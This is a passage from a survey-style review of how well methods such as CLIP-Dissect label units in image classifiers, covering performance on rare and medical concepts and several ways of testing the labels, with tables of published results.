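To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues chose 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 pictures of them from the web and checked the labels by hand. They called the test Let It Wag! and ran 40 models on it. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models in per cent.

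| Training data | Image encoder | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 30.5 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 70.2 | 44.2 | 26.0 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.2 | 56.6 | 19.7 |
| WebLI | SO400M | 83.4 | 67.3 | 16.1 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

The gap between ImageNet and Let It Wag! partly reflects how hard the classes are to tell apart, but comparing models on the same test avoids this problem. The first three models have the same image encoder design, yet the one trained on DataComp-DFN, a collection filtered by another model, beats OpenAI's by 19 points on the rare concepts and by 8 on ImageNet. Better training therefore helped more with rare concepts than with common ones, and a larger encoder added another 15 points. All 40 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current encoders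 may do better.

Replacing CLIP with a newer general model is therefore sensible for labels such as bird species, but it may help less with mammograms. Eggnog is rare in web captions, but it is easy to photograph and looks like other drinks in a glass, whereas a mammogram resembles few other pictures on the web.

Image generators are also less accurate on rare concepts, which matters for labelling methods that test descriptions on generated pictures. Udandarao and colleagues generated pictures of 25 rare and 25 common concepts, then searched a collection of real photographs for the closest match to each picture. The closest photograph showed the right concept less often when the concept was rare, by 13 percentage points for Stable Diffusion XL and 11 for Stable Diffusion v2.

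### Knowing the images

Zero-shot accuracy depends on both telling images apart and connecting them to words. A classifier trained on the image embeddings alone measures the first ability. *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (Takeda and Sakai, 2026) measured it on eight medical datasets by training a linear classifier on most of each model's image embeddings and testing it on the remaining 20%. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for four of the encoders. MedSigLIP is a medical model built on SigLIP, and ResNet-50 was trained without captions.

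| Task | ResNet-50 | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | SigLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 88 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| COVID-19 (CT) | 94 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98 |
| Breast tumours (ultrasound) | 73 | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| Breast tumours (tissue) | 85 | 84 | 85 | 87 |
| Cervical cells | 50 | 57 | 59 | 64 |
| Diabetic eye disease (five grades) | 51 | 51 | 53 | 66 |
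| Skin lesions | 68 | 71 | 76 | 77 |

MedSigLIP beats SigLIP by 5 points or fewer on seven of the eight tasks, and by 13 points on the eighth, grading diabetic eye disease. General image encoders therefore capture much of what these tasks require, but they can miss fine distinctions such as those between stages of one disease.

Some of the high scores may reflect little medical knowledge. ResNet-50 did better than CLIP on COVID-19 and pneumonia, so general visual features are evidently enough to separate those images. The classifiers also used cues unrelated to disease. Some of the breast ultrasound images have words such as "BREAST" or "AXILLA" (armpit) printed on them, and all the vision-language models grouped the images partly by these words. Takeda and Sakai mapped which parts of an image a classifier relied on and found that it used the printed words.

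Training on medical data doesn't guarantee a better image encoder. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figures and captions from medical papers and has the same image encoder design as the CLIP model in the table. The two scored within 4 points on every task, and BiomedCLIP did worse on breast ultrasound, at 74%. Takeda and Sakai blame the charts and diagrams among those figures. They argue that a stronger text encoder during training matters more than medical images, and cite LLM2CLIP, a general model that encodes text with a large language model and scored 94% on brain tumours and 59% on eye disease. But the models they compared also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text encoder.

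### Knowing the words

A linear classifier learns from labelled examples which differences between embeddings matter. Takeda and Sakai also rescaled every coordinate before training, so a small but consistent difference could count as much as a large one. Methods such as CLIP-Dissect have no labelled examples and rely on cosine similarity to a word's embedding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain scans with a tumour have the embedding (0.98, 0.2) and scans without one have (0.98, −0.2). If the embedding of "tumour" is (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity is 0.90 to the scans with a tumour and 0.66 to the others, so the similarity distinguishes the two groups. If its embedding is (1, 0) instead, the similarity is 0.98 to both. CLIP-Dissect then can't assign the label "tumour" to a tumour detector, even though a linear classifier can separate the image embeddings perfectly by the sign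 of their second coordinate.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, tested CLIP's medical vocabulary because they wanted to estimate how similar classes of images look using only the class names. For every pair of classes in two medical datasets, they calculated one similarity from the names, with CLIP's text encoder, and another from the images. They compared the two sets of similarities with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

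| Dataset | Class names | Descriptions by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (five grades of diabetic eye disease) | 0.588 | 0.863 |
| HAM10000 (seven kinds of skin lesion) | 0.279 | 0.653 |

Neither correlation for class names was statistically significant. Five classes form only 10 pairs and seven form 21, so the results are compatible with either a fairly strong relationship or none. When Lai and colleagues replaced each name with a description of 8 to 20 words covering colour, texture and the surrounding anatomy, both correlations rose and became significant (right-hand column). Names such as "moderate" and "severe" give a stage of disease without describing what it looks like, which probably explains part of why the correlations for names were weaker.

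For unit labelling, this suggests adding visual descriptions to the concept list alongside the technical terms. A unit could then get a label such as "small dark red dots on an orange retina", which a specialist can translate into a diagnosis. This may not work well, because it depends on CLIP matching such phrases to images, and the earlier finding was that CLIP makes poor use of descriptive details.

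Another limitation of the test is that it compares names only with names and images only with images. If CLIP matched the names of the five grades of eye disease to the images in reverse order, "no disease" would be closest to the most severe images and the most severe grade would be closest to healthy ones. Neighbouring grades would still be similar and distant grades dissimilar, so the correlation could be perfect even though almost every label was wrong.

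Parashar and colleagues' experiment with common and scientific bird names is more direct evidence because it changed only the names. A similar experiment with medical synonyms, such as "mole" and "melanocytic nevus", would show how much of CLIP's weakness in medicine comes from vocabulary.

### From classification to unit labels

None of these studies labelled units, so any conclusion about labelling is an inference that could overestimate or underestimate how well the models do it. Classification is easier than labelling in one respect, because the model chooses from a limited set of names that includes the right one, whereas CLIP-Dissect may have to choose among 20,000 words, many of them near-synonyms. Units in hidden layers may also respond to edges, textures or parts of objects, but these studies mostly tested whether models could name whole objects or diseases.

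Labelling is easier in another respect, because CLIP-Dissect pools many images and scattered mistakes partly cancel out. If CLIP names 40% of a unit's top images correctly, the right word will probably become the label if the mistakes are spread over dozens of other words, but not if they are all the same wrong word. A list of the model's most frequent mistakes is therefore more useful than its accuracy alone.

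Coverage also varies within a field. General encoders separate many kinds of medical image well but are worse at separating stages of disease, and it is less certain how well they represent medical terms. Models trained further on aerial and satellite images are much better at naming them than the original CLIP. Takeda and Sakai tested no mammograms, and none of the classification sets that Udandarao and colleagues used contains galaxies, so their results are only indirect evidence for mammography and astronomy.

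Someone who wants to label units in such a field can test each term with a few dozen images that show it and a few dozen that don't. They embed the images and the term, then compare the term's average cosine similarity to the two groups. A difference of a few hundredths can be enough for CLIP-Dissect, but a term with the same average similarity to both groups is unlikely to become a label.

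## Tests against known classes and human judgement

The easiest units to check are those in a classifier's output layer, because each is trained to respond to a known class. ResNet-50 has 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet class. The unit trained to respond most strongly to pictures of sea lions, for example, should be labelled "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect on these units as though they were hidden ones, then compared the labels with the class names.

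They scored the labels in two ways. When the concept list consisted of the class names, they counted exact matches. With other lists an exact match may be impossible, so they embedded the label and the class name with a text encoder and took the cosine similarity, which gives partial credit for an answer such as "seal". They did this once with mpnet, a general-purpose sentence encoder, and once with CLIP's own text encoder.

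### Changing the probe images and the concept list

When the candidate labels are the 1,000 class names, random guessing would label 0.1% of the units correctly. The table gives the percentage that CLIP-Dissect labelled correctly with each of its four scores.

| Score | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| WPMI | 23.8 | 47.1 | 87.0 |
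| Rank reorder | 36.3 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2 | 70.5 | 95.0 |

SoftWPMI did best with every set of images. Its 95.0% is far above the 62% accuracy that Miller and colleagues measured when CLIP classified the same ImageNet images one at a time. Pooling many images probably cancels out most of CLIP's mistakes, at least for these classes.

Accuracy fell by about a quarter when the probe images came from Broden instead of ImageNet, and by half when they came from CIFAR-100. SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI also grew, from 8 points with ImageNet's images to more than 22 with the other two sets, even though Oikarinen and Weng had tuned WPMI on these units. WPMI treats a unit's top 28 images as certain to show the concept, which probably hurts accuracy more when few of them do.

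Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's barely changed the result (95.4%). An extra image affects a unit only if it displaces one of the unit's top 100, so adding irrelevant images does little harm, and much less than leaving out relevant ones.

The next table shows the effect of the concept list, using ImageNet's images and SoftWPMI. The numbers are average similarities between the label and the class name.

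| Concept list | mpnet | CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Broden's list of objects, scenes and parts did as well as a longer list of common words, presumably because more of its entries name things that can be photographed. Lengthening the list of common words steadily improved the results, but even a list of 20,000 single words leaves out two-word names such as "sea lion".

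CLIP's text encoder is a questionable choice for scoring these labels. If it places "heron" and "egret" close together, CLIP-Dissect will easily confuse the two, and the mistake will then score as nearly correct. The encoder also gives high similarities to almost any pair of texts. The labels from Network Dissection and MILAN scored 0.69 and 0.71 with CLIP's encoder, but only 0.30 and 0.28 with mpnet. CLIP-Dissect also scores well above both with mpnet, so its lead doesn't depend on using CLIP's encoder for scoring.

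### Comparison with other methods

Network Dissection was bound to do badly on ImageNet's classes because Broden lacks their names, so Oikarinen and Weng ran a second comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes. They used the 267 of its 365 classes whose names appear in Broden, and gave both methods Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 155 units correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection named 117 (43.82%), although only Network Dissection used the human annotations.

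Results on output units call for caution, partly because an output unit produces a single number for each image and has no activation map, while Network Dissection and MILAN were designed around such maps. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which presents another labelling method, leaves MILAN out of its test on output units for this reason. In that test, on the first 100 output units of ResNet-50, the new method produced an interpretation for 99 units and FALCON for 11.

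Bai and colleagues tested Describe-and-Dissect on all 1,000 units and compared it only with MILAN. They excluded CLIP-Dissect because its concept list can contain the class name or a close match, which they considered unfair to a method that writes its own descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.46 with mpnet, below the 0.53 that CLIP-Dissect reached with 20,000 common words. A list that contains the right name is useful to someone who wants to name a unit, but the comparison with CLIP-Dissect provides little evidence about hidden units whose function has no short name.

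### Classes missing from the probe images

CLIP-Dissect labelled 68 of the 177 dog and bird units correctly (38%), even with CIFAR-100's pictures, which show no dogs or birds. Oikarinen and Weng don't say which concept list they used, but correct labels such as "little blue heron" suggest that it was the class names. If so, this result comes from the run that scored 46.2% overall, and accuracy on the other 823 units was only somewhat higher, at about 48%.

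The unit for the little blue heron responded most to some pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, perhaps because of a blue-grey colour or a long neck. CLIP-Dissect can use a resemblance this faint only if CLIP has learned to distinguish individual species and breeds. If CLIP placed every breed name at almost the same point, near "dog", CLIP-Dissect would have no basis for telling the 118 dog units apart. The same applies to technical terms. A unit that detects a "spiculated mass", a breast lump with spiky edges, might respond to pictures of thistles and sea urchins. CLIP-Dissect could label the unit correctly from those pictures only if CLIP associates the term with spikiness.

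### Human ratings of hidden units

Hidden units have no class names to check against, so researchers ask people whether the labels fit. Oikarinen and Weng set the 0.16 cut-off using ratings from two evaluators, who judged 50 random units from each of five layers in two networks. The evaluators answered "yes" if the label described most of the ten images that activated a unit most strongly, "maybe" if it described about half or was slightly off or too general, and "no" otherwise.

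The average across all 500 units was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe the labels as a good match for 65.5% of the units, but each "maybe" answer counted as half a "yes" in this figure. The study also did not compare the labels with random ones.

A larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk included such a comparison. Three workers rated each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, for up to 200 units per layer. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, while labels drawn at random from the concept list averaged 2.61. The raters were therefore rather generous, but they clearly preferred the real labels. The table gives both studies' averages by layer, from earliest to latest.

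| Layer | Evaluators (0–1), ResNet-50 | Evaluators (0–1), ResNet-18 | Workers (1–5), ResNet-50 | Workers (1–5), ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| layer1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 3.48 | 3.58 |
| layer2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 3.41 | 3.56 |
| layer3 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| layer4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 3.71 |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the earliest and latest layers are the easiest to interpret. That is plausible for units that detect a colour, since a rater can easily confirm the label "red" from ten red pictures. But such ratings can't reveal errors like labelling a stripe detector "zebra", because the label may fit all ten images.

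Bai and colleagues showed workers the same kind of display with four labels side by side. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect received an average rating of 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best 51% of the time and the CLIP-Dissect label 23% of the time. The results for ResNet-18 were similar. Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of best label contradicted the ratings that worker gave. They note that they picked the ten images by average activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and that using maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

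Comparing labels with descriptions that people have already written is less reliable. Bai and colleagues tried this on 103 units of ResNet-152, using the descriptions collected for MILAN. Giving every unit the label "depictions" scored higher on average than any of the labelling methods, because people's descriptions of the same unit differed so much that a vague word was closer to them than a specific one. The ranking of the methods also depended on the encoder. CLIP-Dissect came last with CLIP's text encoder and first with mpnet.

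### Beyond the top ten images

Ten images are a tiny part of what a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng examined lower-ranked images for the units that seemed easiest to interpret. The labels usually fitted images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed different things. Labels for colours fitted these lower-ranked images better than labels for objects did. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of each class, exactly 0.1% of the total.

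CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit in a network trained on CIFAR-100 "tulip". When Oikarinen and Weng fitted Linear Explanations to the unit's whole range of activations, "fruit" had the largest weight, 4.59, while "tulip" had 2.43, about the same as "neonate" and "bowl". A rater who sees only the images that activate the unit most strongly cannot discover that it responds to fruit.

Ratings based on top images can also give high scores to labels that are too broad, as SoftWPMI can. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, these ratings measure only recall, the share of the unit's strong responses that the label covers.

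*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also published as *Beyond Top Activations*) avoided both problems by estimating the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all of ImageNet's validation images. Workers saw 15 images at a time and marked the ones that showed the concept. Checking every image would have cost about $600 per label, so two workers judged each of 90 images per label. The study favoured images for which the activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept's presence were both unusually high, then corrected the calculation for this uneven sampling. Evaluating 1,000 labels cost $720 in total.

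Workers made mistakes on about 13% of images, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a single worker would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The study therefore combined the workers' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. One version set this prior at 1% for every image, and the other used SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the average correlations for 100 units in a late layer of each network. The INVERT method chooses among ImageNet's human-assigned labels, and Linear Explanations was limited to one concept per unit.

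| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Workers who saw only top images had preferred Describe-and-Dissect by a wide margin, but it was about level with CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and well behind on the vision transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models describe the most strongly activating images too specifically and vary more in quality from unit to unit. They ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5, which may also have affected the results, although they argue that it didn't reduce performance.

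All the correlations are low. Even at 0.24, the presence of the concept accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activation. Workers' errors and the limit of one short label per unit partly explain the low correlations.

The study's use of SigLIP makes its method less suitable for specialised fields. Using SigLIP as the prior raised CLIP-Dissect's result on the transformer by 0.06 and Describe-and-Dissect's by only 0.02, which may mean that the prior favours labels chosen by a similar model. SigLIP also influenced which images the workers saw, so if it failed to recognise a tumour, they would see few images of that tumour. The workers couldn't make up for this. Oikarinen and colleagues also say that evaluating labels in a specialised field may require expert raters.

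### Everyday classes and specialised ones

The output-unit test shows that CLIP-Dissect depends on its probe images and concept list. It hardly tests how the method performs on subjects CLIP hasn't learned, because ImageNet and Places365 mostly show things that people often photograph and name in captions.

Output units may also be unusually easy to label, because training ties each of them to one named class, while a hidden unit can respond to a texture, a part of an object or several things at once. Hidden units are most like output units in the last hidden layer. Oikarinen and Weng found that hidden units there tend to have labels similar to the names of the classes they most strongly support. They also tried to predict the network's answer for each image by taking the label of the hidden unit that contributed most to that answer and picking the closest class name. This worked for 10.3%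 of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. The comparison supports CLIP-Dissect, but all three percentages are low, so most of these units probably don't simply stand for a class.

Another experiment, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, comes closer to measuring the effect of a model's knowledge. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every output unit with every class name and scored each pair by how well the unit's activations correlated with the presence of the class. They did this once with human labels for the images and once with SigLIP's estimates, then calculated how consistently the correct pairs scored above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

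| Output units | Human labels | SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The units are the same in both columns, so the differences come from SigLIP's errors. The errors are small for ImageNet's classes but considerable for scenes and for broad categories such as "animal", though all are everyday concepts. The study also tested detectors for bird attributes, such as wing colour, and one run scored only 0.47. The paper's description of the set-up and its results table conflict on whether that run used human labels or SigLIP's, so the score can't show how well SigLIP recognises these attributes.

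A direct test of weak coverage would repeat the output-unit test on a classifier with specialised classes, but nobody appears to have published one. In their work on skin lesions, for example, Bouanani and colleagues label hidden units, which have no class names to check the labels against.

A classifier of bird species would be a good first test case, because it has many output units and each class has both a common and a scientific name. CLIP-Dissect would label the units twice, using photographs of the same species as probe images, first with the common names as the concept list and then with the scientific names. When Parashar and colleagues had CLIP classify single photographs, it was 76% accurate with common names and 7% with scientific names. The test would show how much of that gap remains when CLIP-Dissect pools a hundred images.

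Medical classifiers are harder to test this way because they have few classes. With seven kinds of skin lesion, random guessing would label one unit correctly on average. Adding thousands of everyday words to the list would make lucky guesses rare, and would also show whether CLIP scores an everyday word higher than the medical term.

The test would need two further runs on the same units. One would replace CLIP's similarities with human labels for the images, to check that the units detect their classes and that the probe images show those classes. The other would replace CLIP with a model trained on the field, to see whether better coverage fixes the labels. If both runs produced the right names and general CLIP did not, the wrong labels would come from gaps in CLIP's knowledge of the field.

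## Tests that show the network new images of the assigned label

Raters who judge a label from a unit's top images see only pictures that already activate the unit. A tester can instead collect new images of the labelled concept, run them through the target model and measure whether the unit responds more to them than to other images. This can show that the label "spider" is wrong for a unit that detects webs, because many new pictures of spiders contain no web. A stripe detector labelled "zebra" would still pass, because the new zebras have stripes too.

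The new images can come from a search engine or an image generator. A related test uses ordinary photographs and has a second CLIP-like model estimate how well the label fits each one.

### Three methods tested with Google Images

Dalal and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with two other labelling methods on a network they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. The network was a ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, and it classified 86% of its validation images correctly. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 pictures in which people have marked the objects. Dalal and colleagues labelled the 64 units of the last hidden layer, 14 of which never activated.

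One rival was their own method, Concept Induction, which finds labels by logical search. For each unit, it takes as positive examples the images that produce at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, and as negative examples those that produce at most 20%. It then searches for a description that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. The program works from a list of the objects marked in each image, not from the image itself. It links each object to the class of the same name in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. The hierarchy lets the search use a broader class that covers several of the marked objects. The search can also join two classes, as in "road and car".

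Concept Induction scores a description $E$ by the share of examples it classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{fit}(E)=\frac{|Z_1|+|Z_2|}{|P\cup N|}.$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative examples, $Z_1$ contains the positive examples that match the description, and $Z_2$ contains the negative examples that don't. A poor description can score high when a unit has few positive examples. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a description that matches no image at all scores 0.995. This may be why "fire hydrant" scored 0.990 for a unit that later responded to only 6% of new pictures of fire hydrants.

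The other comparison method used GPT-4, which received the object lists and named what the positive images had that the negative ones lacked. CLIP-Dissect received the images without the object lists and chose labels from the 20,000 common English words. It produced 22 distinct labels for the layer.

For each label, Dalal and colleagues downloaded pictures from Google Images, usually between 100 and 250. They confirmed the label only if at least 80% of the pictures in a four-fifths share of this set activated the unit. They ran a Mann-Whitney U test on the remaining fifth, which ranks images by activation and checks whether the label's images rank higher than chance would produce. They compared these images with the pictures retrieved for the same method's other labels.

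For example, Concept Induction labelled one unit "crosswalk". In the first set, 165 of the 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) activated the unit, compared with 29% of the other pictures. In the second set, the median activation was 4.13 for the crosswalk pictures and 0 for the others.

| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a tested label | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Labels that passed the 80% rule | 20 | 8 | 27 |
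| Labels that also passed the Mann-Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct labels among these, as stated in the text | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Distinct labels among these, in the detailed results | 18 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction did best. It had the largest number of distinct labels, but GPT-4's labels were validated for more units. CLIP-Dissect came last on both measures. Repeated labels aren't necessarily wrong, since several units may respond to bathrooms. But many of GPT-4's labels were as broad as "street scene".

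### What counted as a response

The percentages in the results tables evidently count every image that produced an activation above zero, although the captions give the threshold as 80% of the unit's maximum activation. For a unit labelled "night table", 56% of the other pictures were counted as activating it, but their median activation was only 0.35. If more than half of them passed, the threshold can't have been higher than 0.35. That is far below 80% of the unit's maximum, since the median for night tables was 2.50. A follow-up paper by the same group also reprints the percentages under the heading ">0".

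A unit that responds to almost everything can therefore pass the 80% rule easily. The unit labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two halves of a motorway) responded to 96% of pictures of central reservations, but also to 85% of the other pictures.

The Mann-Whitney test is stricter because it compares the two groups, but incompatible labels can still pass it. For one unit, "slope" from Concept Induction, "dining" from CLIP-Dissect and "outdoor scenery" from GPT-4 all passed both steps. For another, both "bathroom" and "living room" passed. The comparison pictures also differed between methods, because they came from each method's other labels. A validated label therefore means that the unit tends to respond more strongly to that label's pictures than to one particular set of alternatives, and a different label might describe the unit better.

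### Why the result doesn't measure gaps in CLIP's knowledge

Concept Induction and GPT-4 both started from objects that people had marked in the images, and CLIP-Dissect did not, so the experiment compares methods that were given different information. It gives some reason to use annotations where they exist, but little basis for predicting what happens in a field that has neither annotations nor a good labelling model.

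The scenes were also ones that CLIP handles well, and it can surely distinguish a bedroom from a road. CLIP-Dissect still labelled one unit "bedroom", although that unit responded to only 9% of bedroom pictures and to every picture retrieved for "road", the label Concept Induction gave it.

For 31 of the 48 CLIP-Dissect labels tested, images of the label did worse than the comparison images. Randomly assigned labels should do worse only about half the time. A mismatch between units or images somewhere in the set-up could produce this pattern, and is a much more likely explanation than CLIP not knowing what bedrooms look like, but the published results don't settle the matter.

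A second analysis found almost no difference between Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect, while GPT-4 did somewhat worse. For each proposed label, Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the concept from the activations of all 64 units. The linear classifiers' average accuracy was 0.915 for Concept Induction's labels, 0.916 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.876 for GPT-4's. Concept Induction's average rose to 0.960 when they kept only the best 22 of its 69 concepts, to match the number from CLIP-Dissect, but this compares the best third of Concept Induction's concepts with all of CLIP-Dissect's.

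The classifiers can't show whether a label belongs to a particular unit, because each one uses the whole layer. The classifier for "Mississauga", the Canadian city, reached 93% accuracy, although the unit with that label responded to only 30% of pictures of the city.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that their hierarchy of concepts could be useful in specialised fields and name medical diagnosis as a subject for future work, but they tested it only on rooms, streets and buildings.

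### Error margins

Even a correct label can mislead if the unit also responds to many other things. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often units in the same network responded to pictures that did not show the labelled concept, a percentage they call the error margin. The table gives the error margin at four thresholds, along with the percentage of pictures of the labelled concept that produced any activation.

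| Label (number of units) | Label's pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (1) | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Buffet (1) | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Skyscraper (1) | 98.7 | 70.4 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Skyscraper (3 together) | 95.4 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Weak activations are a poor sign that the concept is present, and raising the threshold removes most false alarms. Requiring three skyscraper units to respond together also reduces false alarms and misses few real skyscrapers. This suggests that groups of units with related labels may be more reliable than any single unit.

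The buffet unit's 12.4% is the share of non-buffet pictures that trigger the unit. Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong, which can be very different. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. The unit would respond to about 1,225 of the other 9,900. Even if it also responded to all 100 buffets, more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong. A reviewer who wants to use a unit as a detector therefore needs to know how common the concept is as well as the error margin.

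Dalal and colleagues checked whether the margins hold for other images by using 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, to which paid crowd workers had added missing object labels. For 13 of 33 labels, significantly fewer unrelated pictures produced any activation than in the Google set. At the 60% threshold, this was true of 23 labels.

Some error margins were much higher on ADE20K, however. With a threshold of 40%, the crosswalk unit responded to 1.5% of unrelated Google pictures but 9.8% of unrelated ADE20K pictures, perhaps because ADE20K has many other street scenes. An error margin measured on search results may therefore be too low for the images a network handles in practice.

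### CoSy and generated images

A search engine may return few usable pictures for an unusual phrase. *CoSy* uses an image generator instead, so it can test free-text labels. In the main experiments on object classifiers, Stable Diffusion XL generated 50 pictures of each label from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the label. The target model then processed these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs.

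CoSy compares the two sets of activations in two ways. The first is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control picture does. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The second is the mean activation difference,

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

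where $\bar a$ is the average activation in a set and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation in the control set.

CoSy's developers first tried the procedure on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 with randomly chosen ones. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same classes, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The pictures are therefore realistic enough for the test to identify correct labels for everyday classes.

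The next experiment tested labels for 50 hidden units in each of six networks. It included INVERT for comparison, which doesn't use CLIP and chooses among human-assigned image labels. The table gives average AUCs.

| Network (training images) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
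| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect did about as well as INVERT overall, without using image labels. Both methods had advantages in this test. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC on real images, and CoSy also scores labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect's concept list included the class names of each network's training set, along with 20,000 common words.

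MILAN's scores are harder to interpret because the test can't distinguish a bad description from one that is hard to draw. MILAN often wrote descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw in any definite way. Some of these descriptions may be useless, but "white areas" would be correct for a unit that detects white areas.

The same problem affects early layers. In ResNet-18, all the methods tended to score lower in earlier layers, and MILAN and FALCON often scored close to chance. CoSy's developers had turned off FALCON's thresholds for rejecting units so that they had enough units for the comparison. Early units often detect edges, colours and textures, so both the labelling methods and the image generator may have contributed to the low scores.

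### Four methods on the same units

In April 2026, Bouanani and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens, Linear Explanations and their own Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), which subtracts the embeddings of similar images that barely activate the unit. They labelled 200 late channels in each of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k.

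They scored the labels in three ways. Mean activation is the unit's average activation on generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its highest activation on any probe image. Discrimination is the AUC for separating the generated pictures from 500 random photographs. The simulation score is the correlation between the unit's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's estimates of how well the label fits each photograph. The table averages the results over the four sets of units.

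| Method | Mean activation (%) | Discrimination (AUC) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| CSP, full subtraction | 40.9 | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CSP, half subtraction | 39.5 | 0.85 | 0.244 |

CSP with full subtraction had a higher mean activation than the three older methods on all four sets. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was clearest for ResNet-50 (34.4% against 31.1%) and for one of the autoencoders (57.2% against 53.2%). On the other two sets, the difference was within the margin of error.

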